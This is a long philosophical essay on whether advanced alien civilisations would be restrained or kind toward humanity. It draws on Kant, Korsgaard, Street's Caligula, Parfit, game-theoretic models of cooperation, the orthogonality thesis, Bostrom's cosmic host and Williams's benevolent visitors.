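We might hear nothing from alien civilisations even if they are common and do not destroy themselves. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) question the assumption that a successful civilisation would keep growing quickly until it filled the Galaxy. On Earth, rapid growth often exhausts the resources that support it. They argue that the same may be true of expansion through the Galaxy, so that civilisations either grow slowly or expand quickly and collapse.

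If a civilisation's consumption grew by 1 per cent a year, after about 2,500 years it would need 100 billion times the resources it began with. In that time, even a ship travelling at the speed of light could cross only a fortieth of the Galaxy. Growth at that rate therefore has to stop, whatever the civilisation values.

This filter differs from Sagan's because it removes greedy civilisations instead of aggressive ones, though the two may overlap. Brin, a science fiction writer with a doctorate in physics, says in *Xenology* that Sagan and the astrophysicist William Newman suggested truly advanced cultures would hold their population growth at zero. He describes this as making excuses for the aliens.

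A civilisation with a stable population would need our planet less, but it would not necessarily show restraint. It might see a fast-growing neighbour like us as a danger to everyone else.

In "Against the Empire" (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković compares two models of an advanced civilisation: an "empire-state" that keeps acquiring territory and a compact "city-state" that tries to make better use of what it has. He thinks the second is more likely, because beings that had outgrown biology could gain more from improving their computers than from ruling distant colonies, whose messages would take centuries to arrive. He argues that people who expect galactic empires are projecting a habit from human history and biology onto aliens.

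Ćirković is right that expansion is not a law of nature, but his argument is about a civilisation's size and doesn't show that a small one would be kind. Athens was a city-state, yet when the small island of Melos refused to submit to it in 416 BC, the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

### Peters on faith in wiser aliens

Ted Peters, the theologian who surveyed people about the discovery of aliens, thinks scientists who expect aliens to help us have adopted a kind of religion. In *Cutting the Ethical Pie for Engaging ETI*, he calls their belief the "ETI myth" (ETI stands for extraterrestrial intelligence). In this myth, science saves, and if human science cannot save us, an older alien science might. He quotes Frank Drake, who hoped that contact would help us with poverty, energy and medicine.

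Peters points out that the same scientists usually expect life elsewhere to evolve as it did here, through a struggle in which the strong devour the weak. That assumption implies hostile aliens, and he asks how evolution is supposed to produce saviours instead. He also notes that writers on the subject rank civilisations by intelligence, and says he cannot find anyone who ranks them by love, though one could imagine doing so.

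Sagan's answer to the question about evolution is that the struggle could produce peaceful civilisations if the violent ones destroyed themselves, just as it produces cautious animals when the reckless ones get eaten. Peters overlooks this possibility. He also infers hostility from natural selection too quickly, since animals also succeed by cooperating. But even if Sagan is right that the surviving aliens would have stopped killing one another, that gives us no reason to think they would want to cure our diseases.

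Sagan helped to write the Arecibo message, but according to Skeptic, he also advised that a young civilisation like ours should listen quietly.

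## Kant's rational beings and Street's Caligula: does reason lead to restraint?

Sagan expected visitors to be peaceful because most violent civilisations would have died out. Others hope that any beings clever enough to reach us would also be clever enough to see that they should not harm us. Immanuel Kant, who argued that morality is grounded in reason, believed that aliens exist.

### Kant's inhabitants of other planets

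In *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755), Kant wrote that most planets had inhabitants or would have them one day. He thought that living things farther from the Sun were made of lighter, finer matter, which let them think faster. A Saturnian might therefore regard Newton much as we regard an ape. Humans were in the middle, which Kant suggested was morally the worst place. Beings closer to the Sun might be too dull to be responsible for their actions, and those farther out too wise to give in to temptation, which would leave sinners only on Earth and perhaps Mars.

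The young Kant therefore came close to saying that enough intelligence brings good behaviour. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he later argued instead that the moral law binds all rational beings, so the rule against lying applies to aliens as well as humans. Beings bound by the law can still break it. Kant thought that a perfectly good being would follow the law without needing to be told what it ought to do, while beings with other desires would experience it as a duty and often fail to follow it.

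In *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), Kant imagined rational beings on another planet who could think only aloud, even when dreaming, so everyone nearby would hear their thoughts. He could not see how they would respect one another or live in peace unless they were as pure as angels, so he evidently did not expect reason alone to make them kind. Civilisations in the Dark Forest attack because they cannot read each other's intentions, whereas Kant's aliens would have the opposite problem of hearing exactly what their neighbours thought of them.

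### From acting on reasons to respecting other reasoners

Kant's best-known test concerns a false promise. Suppose I borrow money and promise to repay it, knowing that I can't. Kant asks whether I could want everyone in need to do the same. If they did, nobody would believe such promises, and mine would get me nothing. My plan works only if other people don't follow it. An alien that signed a treaty it meant to break would be in the same position.

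A plan to conquer weaker planets is harder to rule out this way. It would still work if every strong civilisation followed it, and a conqueror might accept the risk of meeting someone stronger. But Kant also argued that we must never treat rational beings merely as means. He thought that every rational being cannot help regarding its own existence as something that matters in itself, and that all of them do so on the same grounds. He concluded that whatever makes one rational being matter must make the others matter too.

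Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, gave the best-known modern version of this argument in two lectures at Cambridge. It runs roughly as follows:

1. I can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives me a reason to act.
2. To answer, I need some idea of who I am, such as a parent, an artist or a citizen. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
3. I could give up any one of these roles, but without any I would have no reasons at all. I need them because I am a reflective being, and Korsgaard, like Kant, calls this capacity my humanity.
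4. My humanity is therefore the source of my reasons, and I have to value it if I value anything.
5. Consistency then requires me to value the humanity of others.

A reflective Saturnian would have "humanity" in this sense, because it doesn't depend on species. Korsgaard summarises step 4 as "you must value your own humanity if you are to act at all" (reprinted by Philosophy Bits).

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that something can be a condition of a thing's value without being valuable itself. Medicine would be worthless without disease, for example, but that does not make disease valuable. Korsgaard answers that the requirement comes from what it is to be an agent. A being that cannot govern itself by universal principles fails as an agent, just as a building that gives no shelter fails as a house. David Enoch responds that someone might be content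 to be a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but doesn't accept Korsgaard's standards. The difference would hardly matter to anyone worried about an alien invasion.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso has a practical identity too, with a code of honour that may require him to kill. Korsgaard conceded that the code gives him obligations of a sort, but thought he would have to abandon it if he reflected long enough. An alien civilisation might have mastered space travel without reflecting that far.

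Step 5 is probably the weakest. Korsgaard supports it by adapting Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that no language could be private to a single speaker. She thinks reasons are public in a similar way. If I am hurting you and you ask me to stop, she argues, I cannot hear your words as mere noise, and by understanding them I acknowledge a reason to stop. But people can understand a reason without sharing it. A chess player can see why her opponent wants to capture her queen, but this gives her no reason to help.

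### Street's ideally coherent Caligula

Sharon Street tests arguments like Korsgaard's with an imaginary Caligula, borrowed from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. The real Roman emperor was cruel, but he presumably also wanted to stay alive, and members of his guard murdered him at 28. The imaginary Caligula values making other people suffer above everything. His other values are consistent with that, he has no false beliefs, and he chooses effective ways to get what he wants.

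Street's Caligula can accept much of Korsgaard's argument. He reflects on his wish to torture someone and finds it consistent with everything else he cares about. He values his own power to choose because it lets him choose victims. He knows that his victims can reflect too, and that they have good reasons to escape. He understands those reasons without sharing them, as a chess player understands her opponent's, and uses that understanding to keep his victims from escaping.

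According to Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Street and Korsgaard both think that an agent's reasons depend on the agent's own point of view. Korsgaard holds that some moral judgements are nevertheless true from every possible point of view. Street denies this, so on her view Caligula can have conclusive reasons to torture. Realists such as Parfit can agree with Street that he could exist, but add that he would be wrong.

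A Kantian has to say that nobody could be like Caligula and reason perfectly. Asking Caligula whether he would accept being tortured himself won't expose an inconsistency if he values suffering wherever it occurs, because he will say yes. R. M. Hare faced the same difficulty in 1963 with his example of a fanatical Nazi who would agree to die in a gas chamber if he turned out to be Jewish. Such people are very rare, but that does not show that they have made a mistake in reasoning.

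O'Neill's version of Kant gives a better answer, because Caligula's victims could not adopt a principle that destroys their ability to act. She derives her test from the situation of finite beings who depend on one another and have no instinct or authority to coordinate them. That describes humans well, but it may not describe a civilisation that has never needed anything from us.

The philosopher James Lenman also thinks we can rule out torture for fun, but he bases this on a community whose members work out together how to live. On his account, a Caligula shows that political life has broken down, not that someone has reasoned badly. This helps when Caligula belongs to our community, but two civilisations that have only just discovered each other do not yet share a political life that could break down.

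Korsgaard can reply that anyone who had really reflected would no longer have Caligula's values, so Street's example does not settle their dispute. But nobody has identified a step in Caligula's reasoning that he would have to regard as an error, and until someone does, we should not rely on reason alone to restrain an alien. Evolution is a better safeguard against a whole species of Caligulas, since they would torment one another, but not against a species that was cruel only to outsiders.

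Street has since looked for a way for all agents to agree on ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work from 2016 in which she argues that ethics could be objective if every agent faced the same problem and morality were the best solution. She proposes that this problem is attachment and loss, since we can lose anything we care about. Drawing on Buddhism, she suggests that we can escape it by identifying with awareness itself, which belongs to no one in particular. From that standpoint, another being's suffering matters as much as one's own. Critics doubt that people could live with such detachment from their own lives. An alien might also care deeply about things but accept losing them, and then it would not have the problem that Street thinks morality could solve.

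Even agreement about evidence may depend on a thinker's starting point. Street has claimed that her Darwinian dilemma gives everyone, whatever they value, a reason to accept constructivism. Guardo replies that this conflicts with her view that reasons for belief also depend on the believer's starting point. He imagines Shannon, who usually follows the evidence but sees no reason to accept a conclusion that would make her severely depressed. If constructivism were such a conclusion, Street's argument would give her no reason to abandon realism. Alien realists might be like Shannon, though Guardo adds that the realists we actually meet are not.

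### Parfit on agreement under ideal conditions

Derek Parfit thought Caligula would be missing something. According to Farnam Street, Parfit held that we can see we have a reason to avoid future agony, whether or not we care about it now, just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2. He also held that we have reasons, though not always conclusive ones, to prevent the agony of others.

One objection is that Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham disagreed about ethics, though neither was ignorant or confused. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit replied that we would have similar moral beliefs if everyone knew all the relevant facts, used the same moral concepts, understood and thought carefully about the arguments, and was free from distorting influences. He also argued that the best versions of Kant's theory, of consequentialism and of the view that morality rests on what people could agree to all support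 the same principles. This is a striking result if he is right, but all three theories developed within the same few centuries of European philosophy, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence.

Parfit accepted that his view could be refuted. He wrote that if we had strong reasons to expect deep disagreement even under ideal conditions, it would be hard to believe that we can recognise moral truths at all. An alien species could give us such reasons, but only if it understood our arguments, shared our information, and still saw no reason to spare strangers agony.

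Either side could dismiss the other's judgement by blaming "distorting influences", so a fair test would require both to agree beforehand on what counts as distortion. The choice of question matters too, as it did with the hive-bees. Agreement that one's own agony is bad would be poor evidence for Parfit's view, but agreement that the agony of strangers from another planet is bad would be much better evidence.

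### Hume's powerless creatures and Gauthier's bargain

Perhaps Caligula could be persuaded to restrain himself out of self-interest. Kant thought that even a nation of devils could organise a working state, provided they were intelligent, because each would see the advantage of laws that restrained the others. But the devils would have a government to enforce those laws, and as far as we know there is no such government for the Galaxy.

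In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought common humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could have no property. Hume saw justice as a set of rules about possessions and promises that people adopt because everyone gains from them. A side that can take whatever it wants without risk gains nothing from such rules.

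Hume added that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to imagine themselves in this position, and to throw off the restraints of justice and humanity. In a meeting with a much older civilisation, we would be the weak creatures and would have to rely on the aliens' kindness. Hume traced kindness to human feeling, not to reason.

David Gauthier worked out a modern theory of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He tried to show that people who care only about their own goals would still find it rational to accept moral limits. He had to solve the prisoner's dilemma, which the table shows with our result listed first.

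| | They cooperate | They defect |
|---|---|---|
| We cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| We defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Hobbesian trap, we would want to refrain from attacking if we were sure the others would too. Here we do better by defecting whatever they do, so two selfish parties get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Gauthier's solution is to become the sort of agent who cooperates with others of the same sort and defects against everyone else. Whether this pays depends on how well agents can tell who is who. Let *p* be the chance that two such cooperators recognise each other, *q* the chance that a cheat fools a cooperator, and *r* the proportion of cooperators in the population. With the payoffs above, cooperators do better than cheats when

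*p*/*q* > (1 + 3*r*) / 2*r*.

If half the population cooperates, cooperators must be more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise each other as to fall for a cheat. If only one in ten cooperates, they must be more than 6.5 times as likely. Kant's aliens who think aloud could never fool anyone, so they would easily meet this condition and might live together better than he feared. Civilisations caught in Liu's chain of suspicion would probably not meet it.

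Gauthier's theory has the same limit as Hume's. If another party has nothing to offer and can do no damage, there is no bargain to make with it. Gauthier accepted that animals, and people with severe disabilities from birth, fall outside a morality of mutual advantage. Humans would fall outside it too if an alien civilisation could take anything it wanted from us.

### Cooperation with a hundred-year delay

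Selfish parties can also cooperate if they expect to meet again. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in computer tournaments around 1980. A simple strategy called Tit for Tat won. It cooperated first and then copied the other player's previous move.

Suppose that both civilisations cooperate until one defects, after which the other never cooperates again. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning what a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. If we always cooperate, we get 3 in every round, which is worth

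3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

If we defect, we get 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which means that δ has to be at least 0.5.

A round between human neighbours may last a day, so δ is close to 1. A civilisation fifty light-years away would need at least 100 years to reply. If we discount the future by 1 per cent a year, δ is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and we should defect. At 0.1 per cent a year, δ is about 0.90, and we can cooperate. The longest reply time that allows cooperation is about 69 years at the higher rate and 693 years at the lower.

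Some of this discounting comes from impatience, and some from the chance that one of the parties will no longer exist. If a civilisation cared equally about all its future years and had a 0.001 per cent chance of dying out each year, it could cooperate across a delay of about 69,000 years. So a civilisation that expects to last has much more reason to keep its agreements than one that expects to collapse, even if it is no kinder.

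A high discount factor makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other always to defect, both will defect, however patient they are. The result also assumes that neither side can eliminate the other. Suppose defecting destroys the other civilisation, and the survivor then does as well alone as it did in peace. The survivor gets 5 once and 3 in every later round, which is better than 3 in every round, whatever δ is. Patience no longer encourages cooperation, because nobody is left to retaliate. If the survivor would get only 2 in each later round, because it missed its partner's trade or company, cooperation would again be possible if δ were at least 0.67.

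The post *Alien Axiology* argues that a powerful species should hold back because, in an infinite universe, it will eventually meet a stronger one, and by abusing its power it invites others to abuse theirs. This works only if the stronger species bases its treatment of newcomers on how they have treated the weak. The argument fails if the stronger species would attack regardless, like a Dark Forest hunter, or would forgive past abuses.

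Even where these arguments succeed, they do not produce restraint in the strict sense. They show only that attacking or cheating sometimes doesn't pay.

### Singer and Wright on wider concern

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks reasoning takes people beyond mutual advantage. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he starts with social animals that help their relatives and partners. Once such animals can talk, they have to defend their conduct to the group, and "because it's good for me" will not persuade anyone else. They look for reasons that others could accept, and come to agree that each member's interests count equally. They then find it hard to explain why their own group's interests should count for more than another group's, or a human's pain for more than a dog's. Singer compares starting to reason with stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight.

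In *Ethics for Extraterrestrials*, Wright (2010) uses Singer's idea to answer Hawking's warning about Columbus, but he is less hopeful because he thinks people have mostly recognised the humanity of foreigners when they stood to gain from it. He suggests that Americans became less prejudiced against the Japanese after the Second World War mainly because Japan changed from an enemy into a trading partner and ally. If moral progress works this way, humans who reached an inhabited planet in a century or two might strip it of its resources and move on.

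Wright does see a way out, though it resembles Sagan's. On every world, the power to destroy a planet probably comes before the power to leave its solar system, because the laws of physics are the same everywhere. Surviving the period between the two might require people to get much better at imagining the lives of others, including their enemies. He admits that most species, probably including ours, would then fail the test, and that things would be simpler if Singer were right.

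Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a hard case for Wright. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that it cost the country about 1.8 per cent of its national income every year for sixty years, and it is difficult to see what Britain gained from the people it stopped others from enslaving. But Kaufmann and Pape gave much of the credit to religious Dissenters who wanted to reform their own society, and to the votes those Dissenters controlled in Parliament, rather than to an argument about the equal worth of all humans. The case shows that concern can extend beyond mutual gain, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning extends it.

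Singer's argument also depends on people having to justify themselves to one another. Caligula wants nothing from his victims that he would need to argue for, so he never begins the reasoning that Singer thinks widens moral concern. A civilisation of social beings would have begun it long ago, but its concern could have stopped at its own species, as most humans' concern has.

### The orthogonality thesis

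The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The thesis comes from work on artificial intelligence, where Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in 2012 in reply to people who assumed that a superintelligent machine would also be wise and kind.

Its defenders use "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting what will happen and choosing actions that achieve a goal. This skill seems to be separate from the choice of goal. If you reverse how a chess program scores positions, it will search for the worst move as deeply as it searched for the best. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Greater intelligence would help it build better factories, but wouldn't give it a reason to stop.

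*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* questions this with a case that Parfit invented and Bostrom discussed. A man cares about pleasure and pain on every future day except Tuesdays. On Monday he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational, even though it rests on no false belief. If he was right, and more intelligent beings are better at noticing such errors, very intelligent beings might abandon some goals. Bostrom answered that a being could be irrational in Parfit's sense and still be extremely good at getting what it wants.

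The man does have a practical problem. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recalls Street's point that if his preferences change at midnight, his selves before and after midnight are in conflict. The Monday self may have to plot against the Tuesday self to make sure the operation goes ahead. A cleverer man might want to end this conflict, but he could do so either by ceasing to mind pain on Tuesdays or by starting to care about that pain in advance, so the wish for consistency does not settle which goal he should keep.

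A stronger objection comes from realists who think that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being moved by it. A being that understood everything would then have some motive to avoid cruelty. Defenders of orthogonality can answer that a being might be brilliant at physics and strategy and still never grasp moral truths. This reply works only if strategic skill does not itself bring moral understanding, which is part of the dispute.

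Others doubt that goals and intelligence are as separate in real minds as they are in a chess program. As a mind learns more about the world, it may find that its goal no longer makes sense. Suppose an alien species has devoted itself to pleasing its ancestors' spirits and then discovers that there are none. It has to decide what it wanted all along, and a more intelligent species might decide differently from a less intelligent one. Jessica Taylor has argued on similar grounds that goals are neither independent of intelligence nor fixed by it. This seems right for minds that evolve and learn, though they won't necessarily become kinder.

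If the thesis is true, it refutes the claim that intelligence alone must lead to restraint. *Alien Axiology* relies on something close to that claim when it argues that a species willing to start a galactic war would be too stupid to win one. The thesis does not refute Kant, who described what rational beings ought to do, not what they would do. Nor does it refute Parfit, who predicted agreement in moral beliefs, because beings could share a belief without making it their goal. The thesis is also only about which minds are possible, so paperclip makers and Caligulas could be possible even if nearly every civilisation that had evolved and survived was full of Singers.

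### Wei Dai's six alternatives

In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, the computer scientist Wei Dai lists six answers to the question of what intelligent beings should value, and thinks all of them plausible. The last column gives the view discussed here that seems closest to each.

| Alternative | What we should expect of aliens | Closest view |
|---|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and most advanced species discover and follow them | Mostly shared values | An optimistic Parfit |
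| There are such facts and most beings feel their pull, but other motives compete | Some shared moral values, mixed with local ones | Kant on imperfect beings |
| There are only facts about how to turn one's drives and feelings into consistent preferences | Different values, which each species can get right or wrong | Street |
| There are no such facts, but each individual's reflection settles on an answer | Different values, with no one correct way of reaching them | A more permissive Street |
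| Reflection may lead the same individual to different answers | Perhaps no settled values even in one alien | None of those above |
| There are no facts even about what is rational | No common standard of reasoning | Guardo's Shannon, taken much further |

Dai's example for the fifth alternative is a person whose final values depend on whether they drank coffee before they started thinking. An alien civilisation like that could tell us what it valued this century, but its answer would be poor evidence of which values intelligence leads to.

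The orthogonality thesis is compatible with all six alternatives. Even under the first, where most species have found the moral facts, Dai allows that a few paperclip makers would arise, and expects wiser minds to outnumber or absorb them. So we couldn't tell from Caligula's existence alone which alternative is true; we would also need to know how common beings like him are.

In the comments, one reader suggests that humans might agree under ideal conditions while intelligent beings in general do not. This would fit Street's view that human agreement depends on human nature. Another reader complains that nobody can test any of this. That is true at present, but the alternatives make different predictions about what we would find if we met many civilisations.

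Dai leaves one kind of agreement off the list on purpose. Civilisations with different values might still settle on common rules by bargaining.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, asks what would follow if powerful civilisations had agreed on such rules. He uses "cosmic host" for the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They could be civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent machines, the makers of a simulation we live in, or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, mainly because the universe may be infinite or we may be living in a simulation. His argument does not require another civilisation in the part of the universe we can observe, and he thinks it is arguably not likely that there is one.

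Members of the host might have similar values because advanced societies tend to develop in the same direction. If their values differ, members that can meet might develop norms as human societies do, and those that can't might still coordinate by predicting one another's choices.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how two civilisations could cooperate without contact, by predicting each other's choices. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a distant civilisation reasons enough like us to make the same choice with probability *c*, we can expect 3*c* from cooperating and *c* + 5(1 − *c*), or 5 − 4*c*, from defecting. Cooperating is therefore better when *c* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent, however long a message would take. Many philosophers reject this calculation because our choice does not cause theirs, and we would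 get more by defecting whatever they do. Its defenders reply that two agents who accept it get 3 each, while two who reject it get 1 each. The calculation also assumes that distant minds closely resemble ours, and an alien ethics is interesting partly because they may not.

Bostrom argues that we would have reason to respect the host's norms. Some reasons are prudential, since the host might reward or punish us, and others are moral. For example, if everyone else in a sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to close it. And if moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, Bostrom asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, should be better at finding them than beings who know far more about everything else. He concludes that if humans build a superintelligence, they should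 make it a good cosmic citizen and not insist that human norms prevail.

This could extend protection to Hume's powerless creatures. A civilisation that can crush its neighbour may not know how it compares with the rest of the host. If it might turn out to be weak, it has a selfish reason to support a rule that protects the weak. Bostrom notes that some of the prudential reasons for following such norms depend on this uncertainty, and that a better-informed civilisation might lose them. The protection could therefore disappear once strong civilisations learned how they compared with the others.

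Cannon (2024), in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*, welcomes the idea as theology. He thinks that anything with this role functions as God, whatever we call it, and that it is becoming harder to be an atheist while hoping for a thriving human future. Ted Peters, who accuses scientists of making saviours out of aliens, might see this as confirming his accusation. Bostrom includes supernatural beings among the possible members of the host, but his argument does not depend on their being good.

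The main weakness of Bostrom's argument, as an argument about ethics, is that he says much more about the attitude we should take to the host's norms than about what they require. We can't obey norms that we don't know. If the members of the host differ greatly, there may be few rules that they all accept. If one of them can impose its rules on the rest, those rules look more like orders than norms.

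Bostrom also suggests that cosmic norms, or idealised versions of them, might be part of what makes moral claims true. But suppose most of the host were coherent Caligulas who had agreed to share out the weaker planets and not to interfere with one another's victims. Their norm would be stable and strongly backed, and we might be wise to obey it, but hardly anyone would say we owed it moral respect. Similarly, the train passenger who defers to people who want fresh air would have no such reason to defer if they wanted to throw someone out of the window. If idealising the norm would remove the cruelty, we need to know what standard the idealising uses.

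## Williams's benevolent visitors: must we accept a better ethics?

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), an essay published three years after his death, the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined visitors who are wiser and kinder than we are. That would make them harder to refuse than visitors like Caligula.

Williams's visitors are reasonable, benevolent and moderately good-looking. They have run peaceful societies far more successfully than we have, and have found that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture makes a society unstable. They therefore plan to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators, who accept the plan, and resisters, who ask everyone to stand up for humanity.

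In a harsher version, the visitors study our history and conclude that we are beyond reform, and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Collaborators might want to argue that humans should survive. But they have already agreed to give up their prejudices, and Williams doesn't see how they could be sure that their wish to survive was not another prejudice. At that point, he thinks, the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

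### No judge outside human life

Williams thinks people are confused when they feel that siding with our own species is petty in such a large universe. They feel insignificant because they imagine that human life has failed some test of cosmic importance, but it can't have failed if there is no such test. Human activities matter from our point of view, and visitors would add their own point of view rather than the universe's.

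On this account, people who favour humans may mean only that humans are more important to them, not that humans are more important in any absolute sense. Parents can likewise put their own children first without thinking they are better than other children.

Williams also held that people have a reason to do something only if sound reasoning could lead them to it from what they already care about. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, points out that this starting point includes loyalties, projects and emotional habits as well as desires, and that reflection and imagination can change it. So on Williams's view, we could learn a lot from the visitors. If they showed us that one of our customs caused suffering we had overlooked, we would have a reason to abandon it, because we already care about suffering. But they could not give us a reason by appealing to a standard that no human reflection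 would lead us to accept.

The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu objected in 2010 that on this view, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to start. He thinks we have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whatever we care about. This is a good reply to the charge that Williams's opponents secretly believe the universe cares what happens, since a moral realist can say that torture is wrong without believing that. Grau answers that if there are reasons of this kind, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity. If Grau is right, Savulescu could be right about reasons without having shown that we should collaborate.

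### Is loyalty to one's species like racism?

The resisters appeal to loyalty to their own species, and Williams thinks this is an ethical idea we already have. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. We rarely have to state the idea, because no other animal on Earth can cite membership of its own species as a reason. Williams compares the resisters to Basque separatists. Loyalty to one's people is a moral idea, even for those who think it misguided, although "Basque" is not itself a moral word.

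Peter Singer and others call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism and sexism. Williams replies that racists who had to defend themselves seldom gave "he's black" as their whole reason. They added false claims about intelligence or character. People who say "she's a human being" usually feel no need to add anything. Williams concedes that this does not clear them of prejudice, since a critic could say it only shows how deep the prejudice goes.

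Savulescu calls it an accident that racists offer reasons and people who favour humans don't. Racists could have offered none, and people who favour humans could offer bad ones, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that an accidental fact about us can still be a deep one. That may be true, but its depth doesn't justify favouring humans. A racist who stopped making false claims about intelligence and simply said "he isn't one of us" would be no more reasonable.

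Williams draws another contrast between speciesism and racism. According to him, animals cannot argue with us, so the only question is how we should treat them, but a white man who thought that was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced. The alien visitors can argue, and Williams agrees that anyone who saw them only as beings to be treated well or badly would have misjudged the situation. Their arrival would therefore remove one of the differences he relies on.

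Savulescu also argues that a species is an arbitrary category, defined by genes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half of all people are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he concludes that species membership is not what matters to us. Grau answers that the everyday idea of a human being is older than biology and does not depend on it, so our silicon neighbours would still be human in that sense.

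The American philosopher Cora Diamond made a related point in 1978, when she observed that people do not eat their dead, even when someone has died in an accident and the meat would be good. A corpse has no intelligence or interests to respect, so this practice seems to express something about what a human being is to us. In *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (2018), Diamond argues that Singer and another critic, Jeff McMahan, have misunderstood Williams, and she connects his essay with his criticisms of moral theory. Williams used "ethical theory" to mean an account that gives a general test of which moral beliefs are correct. Singer wants loyalty to humans to pass such a test, but Williams denied that we need one.

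If we use the everyday idea of a human being, Savulescu's objection is less damaging, but loyalty to humanity becomes a less certain guide. If "human" can include people made of silicon, it might one day include visitors who had lived among us for generations. Resisters could then no longer assume that loyalty to humanity meant keeping the visitors out.

### Singer's answer

In a reply published in 2009, Singer says that he would take "the side that does what is right". He finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing us. But if removing us were the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery, he would accept it.

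This answer is consistent, but it requires the visitors to be right, and we would have little besides their word for it. People have often justified conquest by saying that the conquered could not govern themselves. Humans could share all of Singer's principles and still demand a lot of evidence before agreeing to disappear.

Savulescu says that self-interest could make resistance rational even when it is immoral, just as it might make desertion rational for a soldier. Grau complains that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether the collaborators' own moral principles could justify resistance. Still, Savulescu makes clear that the answer to "must we accept it?" may depend on whether we mean what morality requires or what we have most reason to do.

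Utilitarians often appeal to an imaginary observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams thinks that anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would take in happiness too. Grau doubts that happiness would be much comfort. He cites Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Alyosha says he would not agree to make everyone happy if it meant torturing one child to death.

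A judge can weigh the claims of a hundred victims fairly without feeling what each of them felt, so impartial judgement does not seem to require sharing everyone's suffering. Grau may still be right about how the observer would feel.

### Why an impartial civilisation might remove us

The visitors could want us gone without having anything against us, a possibility that Seth Baum, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Shawn Domagal-Goldman consider in *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* Suppose that a universalist civilisation wants as much happiness as possible and counts a human's happiness the same as that of one of its own members. Earth supports about eight billion of us, with an average happiness of, say, 6. If the same resources could support 20 billion of the aliens at an average of 8, the total would rise from 48 billion to 160 billion. The aliens would then have a reason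 to remove us even though they gave our happiness equal weight, unless removing us caused a great deal of suffering.

A civilisation that valued civilisations for their own sake sounds safer. But Baum and his co-authors point out that it might destroy us to protect the others. If it wants as many civilisations as possible to survive, and there is a probability *p* that we will go on to destroy *n* others, it should remove us when

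*p* × *n* > 1.

A 1 per cent chance that we would destroy 200 civilisations would be enough reason for an alien civilisation to destroy us. It would also have a reason to act early, while we were still on one planet and easy to destroy. It might already have noticed our expansion, because greenhouse gases are changing how Earth's atmosphere looks from a distance. The paper suggests leaving the recent history of our atmosphere out of any message, but not denying the damage, in case the recipients already know about it.

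Selfish civilisations may be dangerous too, but a selfish civilisation would have no reason to come unless it wanted something from Earth. It would probably have found better sources of food and labour than humans, but it might want to convert us, sell us things or keep us for entertainment. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane remarked that people keep sea lions partly because the animals can balance balls on their noses, and we might have a similar talent without knowing it. A universalist civilisation, by contrast, would always regard what happened on Earth as its business.

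Williams's collaborators could have real counterparts. According to the 2011 paper, some people already argue that Earth's ecosystems would be better off without us.

### Aliens who always act on their principles

Visitors with better values could also teach us. Ćirković and Katić (2022), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, argue that seeking moral education is admirable and that morally superior aliens could provide it, so supporting the search for them is admirable too. They divide beings into three groups: those that cannot reason about morality; persons, who can but do not always act on their conclusions; and post-persons, who always do.

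They think any civilisation we detect is likely to consist of post-persons. Most Earth-like planets are much older than ours, so civilisations on them would have had more time to become wise and more chances to destroy themselves. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Savulescu have argued that humans need moral enhancement to avoid catastrophe. If so, unenhanced civilisations elsewhere would also tend to destroy themselves, and the survivors would mostly be enhanced beings.

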